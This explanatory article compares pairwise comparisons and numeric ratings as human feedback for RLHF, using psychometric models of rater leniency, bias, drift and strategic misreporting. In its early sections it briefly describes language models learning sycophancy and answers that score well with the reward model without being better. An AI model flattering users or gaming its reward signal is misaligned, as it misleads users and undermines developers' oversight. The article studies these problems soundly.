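# Comparisons or Ratings: Which Form of Human Feedback Better Resists Biased and Strategic Raters

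## Two ways to ask for a judgment, and how raters go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of their answers. The people who judge, called raters, may be paid workers or ordinary users who tap a thumbs-up or choose between two replies. A developer can ask raters for a comparison, in which they choose the best of two or more answers, or a rating, in which they give one answer a score or a thumbs up or down on its own.

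Raters give wrong judgments, sometimes on purpose, in both comparisons and ratings, and the form affects which of their errors end up in the finished model. Researchers in psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with tests and questionnaires, have dealt with a similar problem for decades. People filling in a personality questionnaire may also either choose between statements or score each one, and they too have reasons to distort their answers.

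### From a prompt to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human judgments and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model.

In the middle step, the language model writes two or more answers to a prompt, such as a question or a request, and raters judge them. The developer uses many such judgments to train the reward model, which is usually a language model with an added layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. That number predicts how good a rater would find the answer. The last step needs scores for a great many answers that no human has read, and the trained reward model can provide them. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model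 scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course built on the textbook, writes the quantity to maximise in that last step as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here π is the language model in training, x a prompt, y an answer, and r the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the language model has moved from its starting version, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the score only approximates what people want, so a model trained to raise it can learn to give answers that score well without being better. Systematic rater errors are one cause of this problem. If raters reliably overrate some kind of answer, the reward model learns to score it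 too highly, and the last step trains the language model to produce more of it.

RLHF is one of several training stages. Developers also train models to imitate example answers, and to solve mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check. Human judgments matter most where a computer cannot check the answer. Lambert's examples in *Lecture 8* are the quality of a poem and the kindness of a tone. During RLHF, developers can also train a model on signals other than human judgments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, with weights that the company has to choose.

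### One pair of answers, judged twice

In one of Lambert's teaching examples, the prompt is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes the color to "the way light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff".

A rater asked to compare two answers, A and B, sees both and picks one. If the rater picks A, the record is "A beats B". If the same rater is instead asked to rate the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, they might give A a 4 and B a 2, and the record is two numbers, each attached to one answer.

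To learn from comparisons, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that assigns every item a positive strength. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, raters should pick A three times in four. Neural networks more naturally put out scores that can be negative, so the reward model's score r stands for the logarithm of the strength, and the formula becomes

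$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability. Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, over all pairs of a chosen answer c and a rejected answer j to the same prompt,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{comparison}}=-\log\sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_j)\right)$$

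An untrained reward model that scores both sky answers equally gives A a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and its loss is 0.69. Once A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, the predicted chance is 75 percent and the loss falls to 0.29. If B's score were 1.1 higher instead, the loss would be 1.39.

For ratings, the standard objective is squared error. The reward model predicts the rater's score s for a single answer and pays for the distance:

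$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rating}}=\left(r_\theta(x,y)-s\right)^2$$

A model that predicts 3 for both sky answers has a squared error of 1 on each, and the error reaches zero only if it predicts 4 and 2. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, whereas squared error depends on the value of each. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with both objectives on the same prompts and answers. Raters had compared the answers directly as well as rating them, so the comparisons were not derived from the ratings. A 1-to-5 scale can hide a preference, because two answers may both get a 3 for helpfulness even though one is better.

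Both objectives have variants. Wang and colleagues describe two ways to use raters' judgments of how much better the winner is. A developer can subtract this strength of preference from the score gap inside σ, so that the model needs a wider gap to reach the same loss, or multiply the whole loss by it, so that clear preferences count for more. Often, though, developers discard the strength before training and keep only the winner and the loser. The objective for ratings changes when the rating is a thumbs up or down. The reward model then predicts a probability p that the answer gets a thumbs up, and its loss is −log p if it does and −log(1−p) if it does not.

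### The formats in use in 2025 and 2026

Much of this work happens inside companies. In *Preference Data*, Lambert calls the collection of human judgments one of the most opaque parts of the process. He says it is common to train on comparisons and keep ratings as accompanying information.

Paid raters supply many of those comparisons. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Mercor, which sells human judgments and other training data to AI developers, passed one billion dollars in annualised revenue in 2026. Buyers rarely publish the data they get, but the chip maker Nvidia is an exception. For its *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions judged over 40,000 pairs of answers. Three to five raters judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better"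 for the other, and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. An earlier Nvidia collection had left out ties because its designers said they wanted raters to look harder at small differences instead of choosing a neutral option.

Other projects offer raters different options. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 paid participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories on a five-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters read two long research reports in full and then chose the one they preferred. They could not declare a tie or indicate how strong their preference was.

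Ratings by paid raters usually cover several attributes. The raters for HelpSteer2, the older of the two Nvidia collections, scored every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before they compared the two answers in a pair. Having both scores and a preference from the same rater on the same answers makes the collection unusually useful for comparing the two formats.

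Chatbot users give the simplest ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o whose reward signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ChatGPT users. The company also looks at thumbs and side-by-side preferences when it tests a new model on a small group of users before release. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction users can give its chatbot's replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10 percent in a training set of a million examples. Every reply without a heart counted as a zero, but most of those zeros probably come from people who read the reply and moved on, so a missing heart is weak evidence of displeasure. Meta trained its language model using both this reward model and another trained on raters'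 comparisons.

Public leaderboards collect comparisons from anyone who visits. On Arena, a website that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors can also call a tie or reject both answers. In *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 note to users, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the total at more than 82 million votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, scoring whole language models rather than single answers. The votes can also reach training, since Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some of visitors' feedback with developers to help them build better models.

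### The same choice in questionnaires

In psychometrics the counterpart of the comparison is forced choice, a format in which the respondent picks or ranks statements within a block. An item in a personality questionnaire might look like this:

> Which statement describes you best?
> (a) I finish what I start.
> (b) I put people at ease.
> (c) I stay calm under pressure.

The counterpart of the rating is single stimulus. The respondent sees one statement at a time and marks a scale of agreement or frequency:

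> I finish what I start.
> 1 (strongly disagree) 2 3 4 5 (strongly agree)

These items show the appeal of forced choice. A job applicant can claim full marks on every single-stimulus statement, but in a forced-choice block has to give up two good qualities to claim the third. The drawback is that simple ways of scoring the blocks rank traits within one person and cannot compare people.

The parallel with raters is imperfect because their motives may vary more than those of job applicants. Applicants describe themselves and want to look good, so nearly all of them bias their answers in the same direction, and the designer of the questionnaire can guess which. A rater judges an answer that a model wrote and usually gains nothing if that answer looks good. Raters may want to finish fast, to be agreeable, or to steer the model towards some view or product, so their biases may differ from one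 rater to the next. The effects differ too, since an applicant's exaggeration raises the applicant's own score, while a rater's false report is pooled with thousands of others and changes a model that other people will use.

A result about job applicants applies to raters only where the same mechanism operates. A block of equally attractive statements may stop people from praising themselves but do nothing about a tired worker who clicks at random. Raters most resemble applicants when they judge answers about their own plans, essays or opinions. Someone who prefers the reply that calls their business idea brilliant is acting much like an applicant who gives themselves inflated marks on a questionnaire.

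### Four kinds of rater error

Uniform rater error shifts or stretches all of a rater's judgments in the same way. A lenient rater gives the two sky answers 5 and 3 where a colleague gives 4 and 2. A rater whose standards drift may be strict in the first week of a project and lenient by the fourth.

Answer-dependent bias varies with some feature of the answer, so it can favour one answer in a pair over the other. Lambert lists length, formatting and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) among the features that distort human judgments.

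A rater who misreports to change the outcome holds one opinion but reports another. For example, an Arena voter might recognise a favourite company's model by its style and vote for it no matter how poor its answer is. Han and colleagues describe the feedback from Meta's users as "occasionally adversarial".

Raters who make little effort, such as those who skim the opening lines and click, give judgments that have little connection to either answer. Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters can also have no opinion and answer anyway, to be cooperative or to satisfy the demands of the task.

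These errors can leave similar records. A rater who picks the longer answer in nine pairs out of ten may find long answers more helpful, may have stopped reading and taken length as a sign of quality, or may work for a company whose model writes long answers. Ghafouri and colleagues propose separating some of these cases by giving the rater the same item again in a later session, rewording the question, or shuffling the order of presentation. A rater whose choices flip under these checks probably had no firm preference. The checks are much weaker against deliberate misreporting, because a strategic rater can give the same false answer every time.

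## Which rater errors a comparison cancels

A comparison records only which of two answers seemed better to the rater. An error that makes both answers seem better by the same amount therefore doesn't affect the choice, but an error that raises the rater's impression of only one can. Much of the difference between comparisons and ratings follows from this.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

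In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. He assumed that each look at a specimen produces an impression on a scale, and that this impression varies between occasions around a most common value. If specimen A produces the impression a and specimen B the impression b, the observer prefers A when a − b is positive and B when it is negative.

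Because impressions vary, an observer who compares the same two specimens many times will not always choose the same one. Thurstone used the share of choices that go to A to work out how far apart the typical impressions are:

$$\mu_A-\mu_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2-2r\,s_A s_B}$$

Here μ is the typical impression of a specimen and s is how much that impression fluctuates. The share of choices that go to A, expressed in standard deviations of a normal curve, is x, so x is 0 if the observer picks A half the time and 1 if the observer picks A 84 percent of the time. The correlation r measures whether the two impressions go up and down together. In Thurstone's example, an observer in a generous mood sees both handwriting samples as a little better than usual.

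Such a mood does not harm the comparison. Suppose the typical impressions of the two specimens differ by 0.5 and each fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1. If the fluctuations are unrelated, the observer picks the better specimen 64 percent of the time. If half of the variation comes from moods that affect both specimens equally (r = 0.5), the observer picks it 69 percent of the time, because that half cancels out of the difference.

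The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure, with a slightly different curve for turning the difference into a probability.

### What drops out of a choice and what stays

Brown, Inceoglu and Lin (2016), in *Preventing Rater Biases in 360-Degree Feedback by Forcing Choice*, used Thurstone's law to work out which biases a forced choice removes. They were studying colleagues' appraisals of managers, but the algebra applies to any two options. Let t be the value a rater truly feels for an option, and suppose the rater expresses c·t + d instead. The number d is the rater's leniency, or severity if it is negative, and c is how widely the rater spreads judgments over the scale. The difference between the two expressed values is

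$$(c\,t_A+d)-(c\,t_B+d)=c\,(t_A-t_B)$$

The leniency d cancels out of the difference. The stretch c remains, but a positive c cannot change the difference's sign, and the choice depends only on that sign. A rater with a negative c, perhaps from misreading the instructions, would pick the worse answer every time.

A comparison also cancels nonlinear distortions. A rater might score most answers near the top of the scale and still rank them correctly. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) treats each rater's use of the scale as an unknown function and assumes only that a better item gets a higher score, which leaves the rater's own ranking intact.

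Brown and colleagues add that c and d need to be constant only within a block of options and can change between blocks. A rater may therefore become more lenient over a month without distorting any comparison, as long as they judge both answers in each pair by the same standard.

The Bradley–Terry loss makes the same subtraction, so adding a constant to the scores of both answers doesn't change the loss, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves. The subtraction removes a rater's leniency, but it also removes any information about whether both answers were good or both were poor.

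Other biases affect some options more than others. Brown and colleagues write the expressed value as t + λf, where f is the bias and λ is how strongly a particular option is exposed to it. The difference is then

$$(t_A+\lambda_A f)-(t_B+\lambda_B f)=(t_A-t_B)+(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)\,f$$

If the two weights are equal, the last term is zero and the bias cancels. Leniency is the special case in which every option has the same weight. If the weights differ, part of the bias stays in the choice and can outweigh the true difference. Thurstone, who had noticed this problem, thought it safe to pool the judgments of a group of observers unless prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen divided the group.

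Questionnaire designers try to equalize the weights through desirability matching, which means putting equally attractive statements in the same block. An applicant choosing between "I finish what I start" and "I lose my temper easily" knows which one an employer wants to read. The choice between "I finish what I start" and "I put people at ease" is harder to exploit.

A developer could similarly match answers by pairing each flattering answer only with an equally flattering one. But if every pair were matched, the comparisons would contain no evidence about how to score a flattering answer against a plain one. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward model can meaningfully compare only features that similar training comparisons connect. The language model will produce both kinds of answer during training, so the reward model would have to score them against each other without that evidence.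 Questionnaire designers don't have this problem because they never need to know whether finishing what one starts is better than putting people at ease.

### One pair of answers in both formats

Suppose answer A has a quality of 5 on a ten-point scale and contains no flattery. Answer B has a quality of 4.5 and contains one unit of flattery, such as an opening line calling the user's question perceptive. For now, the raters ignore flattery and can give half points.

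Suppose answer A deserves a 5 and answer B a 4.5. A strict rater, who takes a point off everything, rates A, and a lenient rater, who adds a point to everything, rates B. A gets a 4 and B gets a 5.5, which puts them in the wrong order. Either rater would have chosen A if asked to compare the two answers, since the strict rater would give them 4 and 3.5 and the lenient rater 6 and 5.5.

If half of all raters are strict and half are lenient, and the developer draws one at random for each answer, the ratings come out in the wrong order one time in four. With many raters per answer, the averages approach 5 and 4.5. A developer can therefore average out leniency by paying for more ratings, as long as lenient raters do not systematically get one kind of answer, whereas a comparison removes it with a single judgment.

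If each unit of flattery adds 0.8 to how good an answer seems to raters, B seems like a 5.3 to a rater who is neither strict nor lenient, and B wins the comparison.

| Rater | A feels like | B feels like | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, ignores flattery | 4 | 3.5 | A |
| Lenient, ignores flattery | 6 | 5.5 | A |
| Neutral, ignores flattery | 5 | 4.5 | A |
| Strict, likes flattery | 4 | 4.3 | B |
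| Lenient, likes flattery | 6 | 6.3 | B |
| Neutral, likes flattery | 5 | 5.3 | B |

In the Bradley–Terry model, where choices are uncertain, the chance that A wins falls from 0.62 to 0.43. More raters make this worse, because about 574 out of 1,000 comparisons would go to B and the developer could be confident of the wrong order. Averaged ratings would also put B first, settling at 5 for A and 5.3 for B.

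The comparisons also don't reveal the bias. A 0.43 chance of choosing A corresponds to a score gap of −0.3. That could be a true gap of 0.5 in A's favour minus 0.8 for flattery, or B could really be better by 0.3. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that any proposed scores for the answers will fit the observed choices exactly under some set of default leanings towards one option or the other. Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model can settle which explanation is right.

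Researchers can learn more about the leftover term by making stronger assumptions. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. They added the leftover term to the Bradley–Terry model as the difference between the two answers on features such as length and bold text, and assumed that each feature has the same effect in every vote. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11 percent higher odds of winning, after adjustment for the model that wrote it and for the other features. That would move an even contest to about 53 to 47. The flattery in the example has a far larger effect, more than doubling B's odds. Even with the added assumptions, the researchers could not tell how much of a feature's effect is bias, because well-presented answers may also be better.

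### What rounding hides

Most rating scales allow only whole numbers. On such a scale, the neutral rater who likes flattery gives A a 5 and rounds B's 5.3 down to 5, so the ratings tie, while the comparison favors B, the worse answer. This tie doesn't show that ratings resist flattery, because the scale is too coarse to record a difference of half a point, whatever its cause. Without the flattery, the same rater would round B's 4.5 up to 5, and the ratings would still tie even though A is better.

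The protection also disappears when many raters contribute. Suppose their leniency varies evenly over a range of one point. For about three in ten of them, a rounding boundary will fall between A and B, so they will score B a point higher. The rest will give a tie. On average B leads by 0.3, the same biased gap that rounding seemed to hide.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the coarsest rating scale. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) points out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different raters. If everyone gives a thumbs-up to anything they would score 5 or higher, the strict rater rejects A and the lenient rater approves B, even if neither cares about flattery.

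Ties of this kind are common, at least among LLM judges, which are language models used in place of human raters. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs of answers in which only one answer uses information about the user appropriately. Five LLM judges scored every answer from 1 to 5 and also compared the answers in each pair directly. The scores tied in 35.9 percent of cases and favored the better answer in 63.0 percent, which leaves only about 1 percent in the wrong order. The comparisons were right 89.0 percent of the time. Breaking the ties at random would raise the ratings' accuracy to about 81 percent, so the comparisons still identified the better answer more often. But they also picked the worse answer more often than the ratings did, because a judge that has to choose will sometimes choose wrongly where a coarse scale would have recorded a tie.

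Human experts show a similar advantage for comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings in both formats and agreed with one another more closely when comparing than when rating.

### How ratings can get the same cancellation

A developer can also subtract ratings. If each rater scores both answers in one sitting, the strict rater gives 4 and 3.5 and the lenient rater gives 6 and 5.5, a difference of 0.5 in both cases. Training only on these differences removes leniency as thoroughly as a comparison does, and keeps some information about the size of the gap. A rater who stretches the scale will still exaggerate that gap, and rounding can still erase it.

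Judges can score two answers differently when they see them side by side than when they rate them separately. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a check on 500 pairs in which judges scored both answers together from 1 to 7. In 58 percent of pairs, those scores implied a different order from separately collected ratings. The paper suggests that judges attend to different qualities when they see two answers at once. A developer who wants the errors to cancel therefore has to collect the ratings in pairs from the start.

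If each rater sees answers to different prompts, the developer can instead centre the scores by subtracting each rater's average. Suppose both raters have scored many answers whose quality averages 4. The strict rater's average score is 3 and the lenient rater's is 5, so A is 1 point above its rater's average, B is 0.5 above, and A correctly ranks first again. But this works only if the raters saw answers of similar average quality. If the strict rater received a better batch, with an average quality of 5, that rater's average score would be 4. A would then score no higher than average, and B would again appear to be better.

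Centring also assumes that raters differ by a constant amount. Wang and Shah argue that real differences are often more complicated, and that there may be too few scores per rater to estimate them. They quote the program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful". *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which had 100 participants judge computer-generated gestures, recommends normalisation only as a partial remedy for raters not trained to use the scale.

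Wang and Shah proved that scores can contain useful information beyond the ranking even when raters' scales are unknown, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. In their simplest case, two raters with arbitrary scales each score one of two items, assigned at random. Choosing the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores is always better than a coin toss, while choosing it every time is no better than a coin toss in the worst case.

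The earlier example shows why. If the strict rater gets A, A scores 4 and B scores 5.5, which is the wrong order with a gap of 1.5. If the strict rater gets B, A scores 6 and B scores 3.5, which is the right order with a gap of 2.5. The gap is larger when the order is right, so it helps to trust large gaps more than small ones. One of the formulas that Wang and Shah suggest picks the better answer about 53 percent of the time, slightly better than guessing. A single comparison by either rater would have been right every time, but the formula works even though no rater saw both answers.

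### What the algebra assumes

A comparison cancels a rater's leniency or harshness only if the rater applies the same standard to both answers. Suppose a rater scores A at 5, then becomes 0.6 points more lenient before reading B. B now feels like 5.1 instead of 4.5, so the rater picks the worse answer even though it didn't flatter them. Standards that shift over weeks will hardly move in the minutes between two short answers. The risk is greater when raters read two long research reports in full before they choose.

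Reading one answer can also change the rater's impression of the other, an effect Thurstone called contrast. For example, an unusually fine handwriting sample makes the sample next to it look slightly worse. Thurstone expected the effect to be small for complex specimens such as handwriting. Because contrast tends to exaggerate an existing difference, it is more likely to distort the size of that difference than to change which answer the rater prefers.

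Order effects are a problem that comparisons create for themselves. If raters lean towards whichever answer they see first, the bonus goes to one answer only, and subtraction cannot remove it. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, handle this by adding an order term δ to the model, which in the notation used here gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B+\delta)$$

when A comes first. They also randomised the order in which human raters saw the answers. Randomising keeps either answer from getting the bonus more often, but it has a cost. With a score gap of 0.5 and an order bonus of 0.8, A wins 79 percent of the time when it comes first and 43 percent when it comes second. The average is 61 percent, against 62 percent without the bonus. The better answer stays ahead, and the gap looks a little smaller than it is.

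The order of the answers strongly affects LLM judges. Ai and colleagues found that even the most stable of eight models changed about a quarter of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which language models chose between texts by people and texts by other models. In the median experiment, position decided the choice for 40 percent of items. Human voters may be less affected. Visitors to Compar:IA chose the answer labelled A in 49.94 percent of their votes, but this is weak evidence because the published data balance the two positions by construction.

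Averaging over many raters works only if their remaining errors are independent and don't lean in a common direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters who work under stress. A comparison would cancel the effect of a state of mind that lowered a rater's opinion of both answers equally, but not of one that made comforting answers more appealing. The latter could affect many raters who share an employer and working conditions. In one illustration, a fifth of all comparisons come from stressed raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference then shifts by 3 points, however many raters take part. If the raters' errors are also correlated, 1,000 raters may provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has yet measured such an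 effect in comparisons used for RLHF.

The derivation also assumes that an answer feels the same to a rater in both formats. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from the 1970s in which people chose one of two options but rated the other higher. If the format can change which answer people prefer, it can also change how much flattery counts. In the example, B wins whenever a unit of flattery is worth more than 0.5. A rater who sees a plain answer next to a flattering one might notice the flattery and discount it to 0.3, and would then choose correctly. Another might enjoy the flattery more because of the contrast. The algebra can't determine which of these happens, so only experiments can show which format better resists flattery.

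## Lenient raters, uneven scales and drift

A rater's leniency cancels out when they compare two answers, so the case for comparisons is strongest where raters differ most in leniency. The case is weaker if developers have an easier way to remove those differences from ratings. Most measurements of these differences come from essay marking and medical exams, where schools have long had to work out whether a low mark meant a weak candidate or a strict examiner.

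### How far apart raters are

Estimates of how much raters affect grades vary widely between exams. In *Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination*, 23 raters graded 169 medical students on a five-point scale. After adjustment for the students' skill, the raters accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation in grades at a station, which is one task in a practical exam. The medical case a student drew accounted for only 4 to 9 percent. Examiners accounted for less of the variation in other clinical exams, from 0.4 to 18 percent, according to Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*. For essays, *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* cites strong evidence that some raters are substantially more severe or lenient than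 others.

Telling raters how strict they are may not bring their standards closer together. *“On the same page”?* found no evidence that giving general practitioners who mark clinical assessments feedback on their own severity narrowed the differences between them. The examiners were also poor at estimating how strict they were, and their estimates got worse after the feedback.

These figures may understate the problem for AI developers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that testing companies employ large pools of trained raters, many of whom do the work for years, and that some research has found no large rater effects among them. AI developers often hire raters through crowdsourcing sites or for short projects. In a smaller, less trained pool, a few unusual raters can distort the results.

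### The many-facet Rasch model

Psychometricians usually deal with severity by estimating it and taking it out. Their most common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which treats a score as the joint result of several things, or facets: the answer, the quality on which the rater is judging it, and the rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this version:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}$$

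The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater j gives answer n a score of k rather than k − 1 on dimension i, which is a quality such as accuracy or coherence. On the right, θ is how good the answer is and δ is how hard it is to score well on that dimension. The rater's severity is ρ, which is higher for stricter raters and negative for lenient ones. The last term, τ, is the threshold between scores k − 1 and k, and each rater has their own set of thresholds.

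Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the dimension has average difficulty (δ = 0) and the threshold between "fair" and "good" is 0.5. For a lenient rater with ρ = −0.5, the right side is 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the rater picks "good" over "fair" 73 percent of the time. For a strict rater with ρ = 0.5, the right side is 0 and the two scores are equally likely.

The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale. If they lie far apart, an answer has to be exceptionally good or bad to leave the middle, so the rater gives nearly everything a 3, 4 or 5 out of 7. Psychometricians call this centrality. If the thresholds lie close together, the rater jumps from one end of the scale to the other, which is called extremity. A central rater makes good and bad systems look alike, and subtracting that rater's average score does not fix this.

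The model can distinguish a strict rater from a bad batch of answers only if raters' batches overlap. If one group of raters scores only the first half of the answers and another group only the second half, low scores in the first half could have either cause. Any two raters must therefore have scored some of the same answers or be linked through a chain of raters who did. With these links, the model can correct for strictness even when raters receive batches of different quality, which subtracting each rater's average cannot do.

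### Correcting the scores of OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had released with one of its early RLHF projects. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences.

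At least two raters scored each of 371 summaries, so the researchers could check agreement. They used weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.50 because raters gave so many 7s that they would often have matched by chance.

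Most raters had a severity near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale.

T5, which was trained on human-written summaries, had the highest raw average of the language models. Another model trained on such summaries came second, and a model trained with RLHF came third. After correction, two RLHF models ranked highest, ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the larger RLHF model's low raw average to severe raters, especially rater 10. A developer who relied on the raw averages might have chosen the wrong training method.

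Severity may not explain so large a change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. A simpler model with no terms for raters had already moved the larger RLHF model from third place to second. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted their model to each system separately, because they could not estimate a joint version. Separate fits share a zero point only under an added assumption, such as that the raters of each system were equally strict on average. They call the analysis a proof of concept. It shows how much a ranking can depend on the way raters are modeled, but not which ranking is right.

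Comparisons of two summaries of the same article would have needed no such model.

### Standards that move

The model above gives each rater one severity for the whole project. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets it change from day to day. In the notation used here, rater j's severity on day t follows

$$\rho_{j,t}\sim N\left(\rho_{j,t-1},\,\sigma_j\right)$$

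The model treats a rater's severity each day as the previous day's severity plus a random step, and σ is the typical size of that rater's steps. A rater with steady standards has a σ near zero. Earlier models estimated each day's severity separately, which wastes information because a rater who was strict on Monday will probably be strict on Tuesday.

Uto had ten raters score 134 student essays on a five-point scale over four days, a quarter of the essays each day, in random order. The table gives the estimated severity of four of the raters. One unit is about one standard deviation of essay quality, and higher numbers mean stricter marking.

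| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.94 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| 4 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Rater 4's leniency changed by almost 0.6 units between the second day and the fourth, and rater 6 became steadily more lenient over three days. The other eight raters changed by 0.2 units or less. The permanent differences between raters were larger, with raters 3 and 6 already 1.4 units apart on the first day. In this group, a developer would have gained more from correcting for differences between raters than for changes over time.

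The estimates lean towards stability because the model initially assumes that most raters drift little, and there were only about 33 essays per rater per day to correct that assumption. But the model can detect strong drift. When Uto asked an extra rater to become stricter every day, that rater's estimated strictness rose from −1.19 to 0.32.

Drift can also occur within a single session. Yeates and colleagues studied a practical exam for medical students in which some examiners also scored videos of students between live candidates. Half of these examiners saw a given video early in the session and half saw it late. The same videos averaged 19.9 points when seen early and 18.6 when seen late, on a scale from 6 to 27, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. However, scores for the exam as a whole showed no steady trend.

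Earlier studies disagree about the direction of drift. Yeates and colleagues cite McLaughlin and colleagues, who found that examiners became more lenient by 0.88 percentage points per station, or almost 9 points over a ten-station exam. Hope and Cameron found that examiners became stricter, by about 3 points from the first group of students to the last. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for tiredness and has to measure drift in each project.

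Drift harms ratings most when the answers change over the same period. A developer who collects ratings over several months on answers from successively newer models can't tell whether the answers are getting better or the raters more generous, unless the raters also rescore some of the old answers. Drift hardly affects comparisons. If the examiners who watched the videos changed gradually, their standards moved by roughly 0.15 points from one performance to the next, so two answers judged one after the other would face almost the same standard.

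Ratings given in sequence can also include an implicit comparison with the previous item. In three experiments that Yeates and colleagues review, examiners gave lower scores to a candidate who followed a strong one and higher scores to a candidate who followed a weak one. In one experiment, this effect accounted for 24 percent of the variation in scores, while differences in examiners' strictness accounted for 18 percent. Yeates and colleagues found no such effect in their own exam, where examiners had detailed marking schemes and knew the correct diagnosis in advance. Where the effect occurs, a rating depends partly on the answer the rater saw before it, and records seldom show which answer that was.

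### Managers rated and ranked at the same time

A rater's general impression of a person or an answer can influence every specific judgment about them. Psychologists call this the halo effect. An employee who likes a manager may score that manager highly for planning, creativity and written communication without thinking about any of them.

Brown and colleagues had unusually good data for studying the problem. Between 2004 and 2011, 21 British organisations asked managers and their bosses, colleagues and subordinates to fill in the same questionnaire about the managers. This produced 4,675 assessments of 922 managers. The questionnaire has 160 statements about 16 competencies, arranged in 40 blocks of four. One block contains the statements "is entrepreneurial", "draws accurate conclusions", "leads the team" and "produces imaginative solutions". Raters scored each of the four statements on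 a five-point scale from "hardly ever" to "nearly always", then marked which one described the manager best and which least well.

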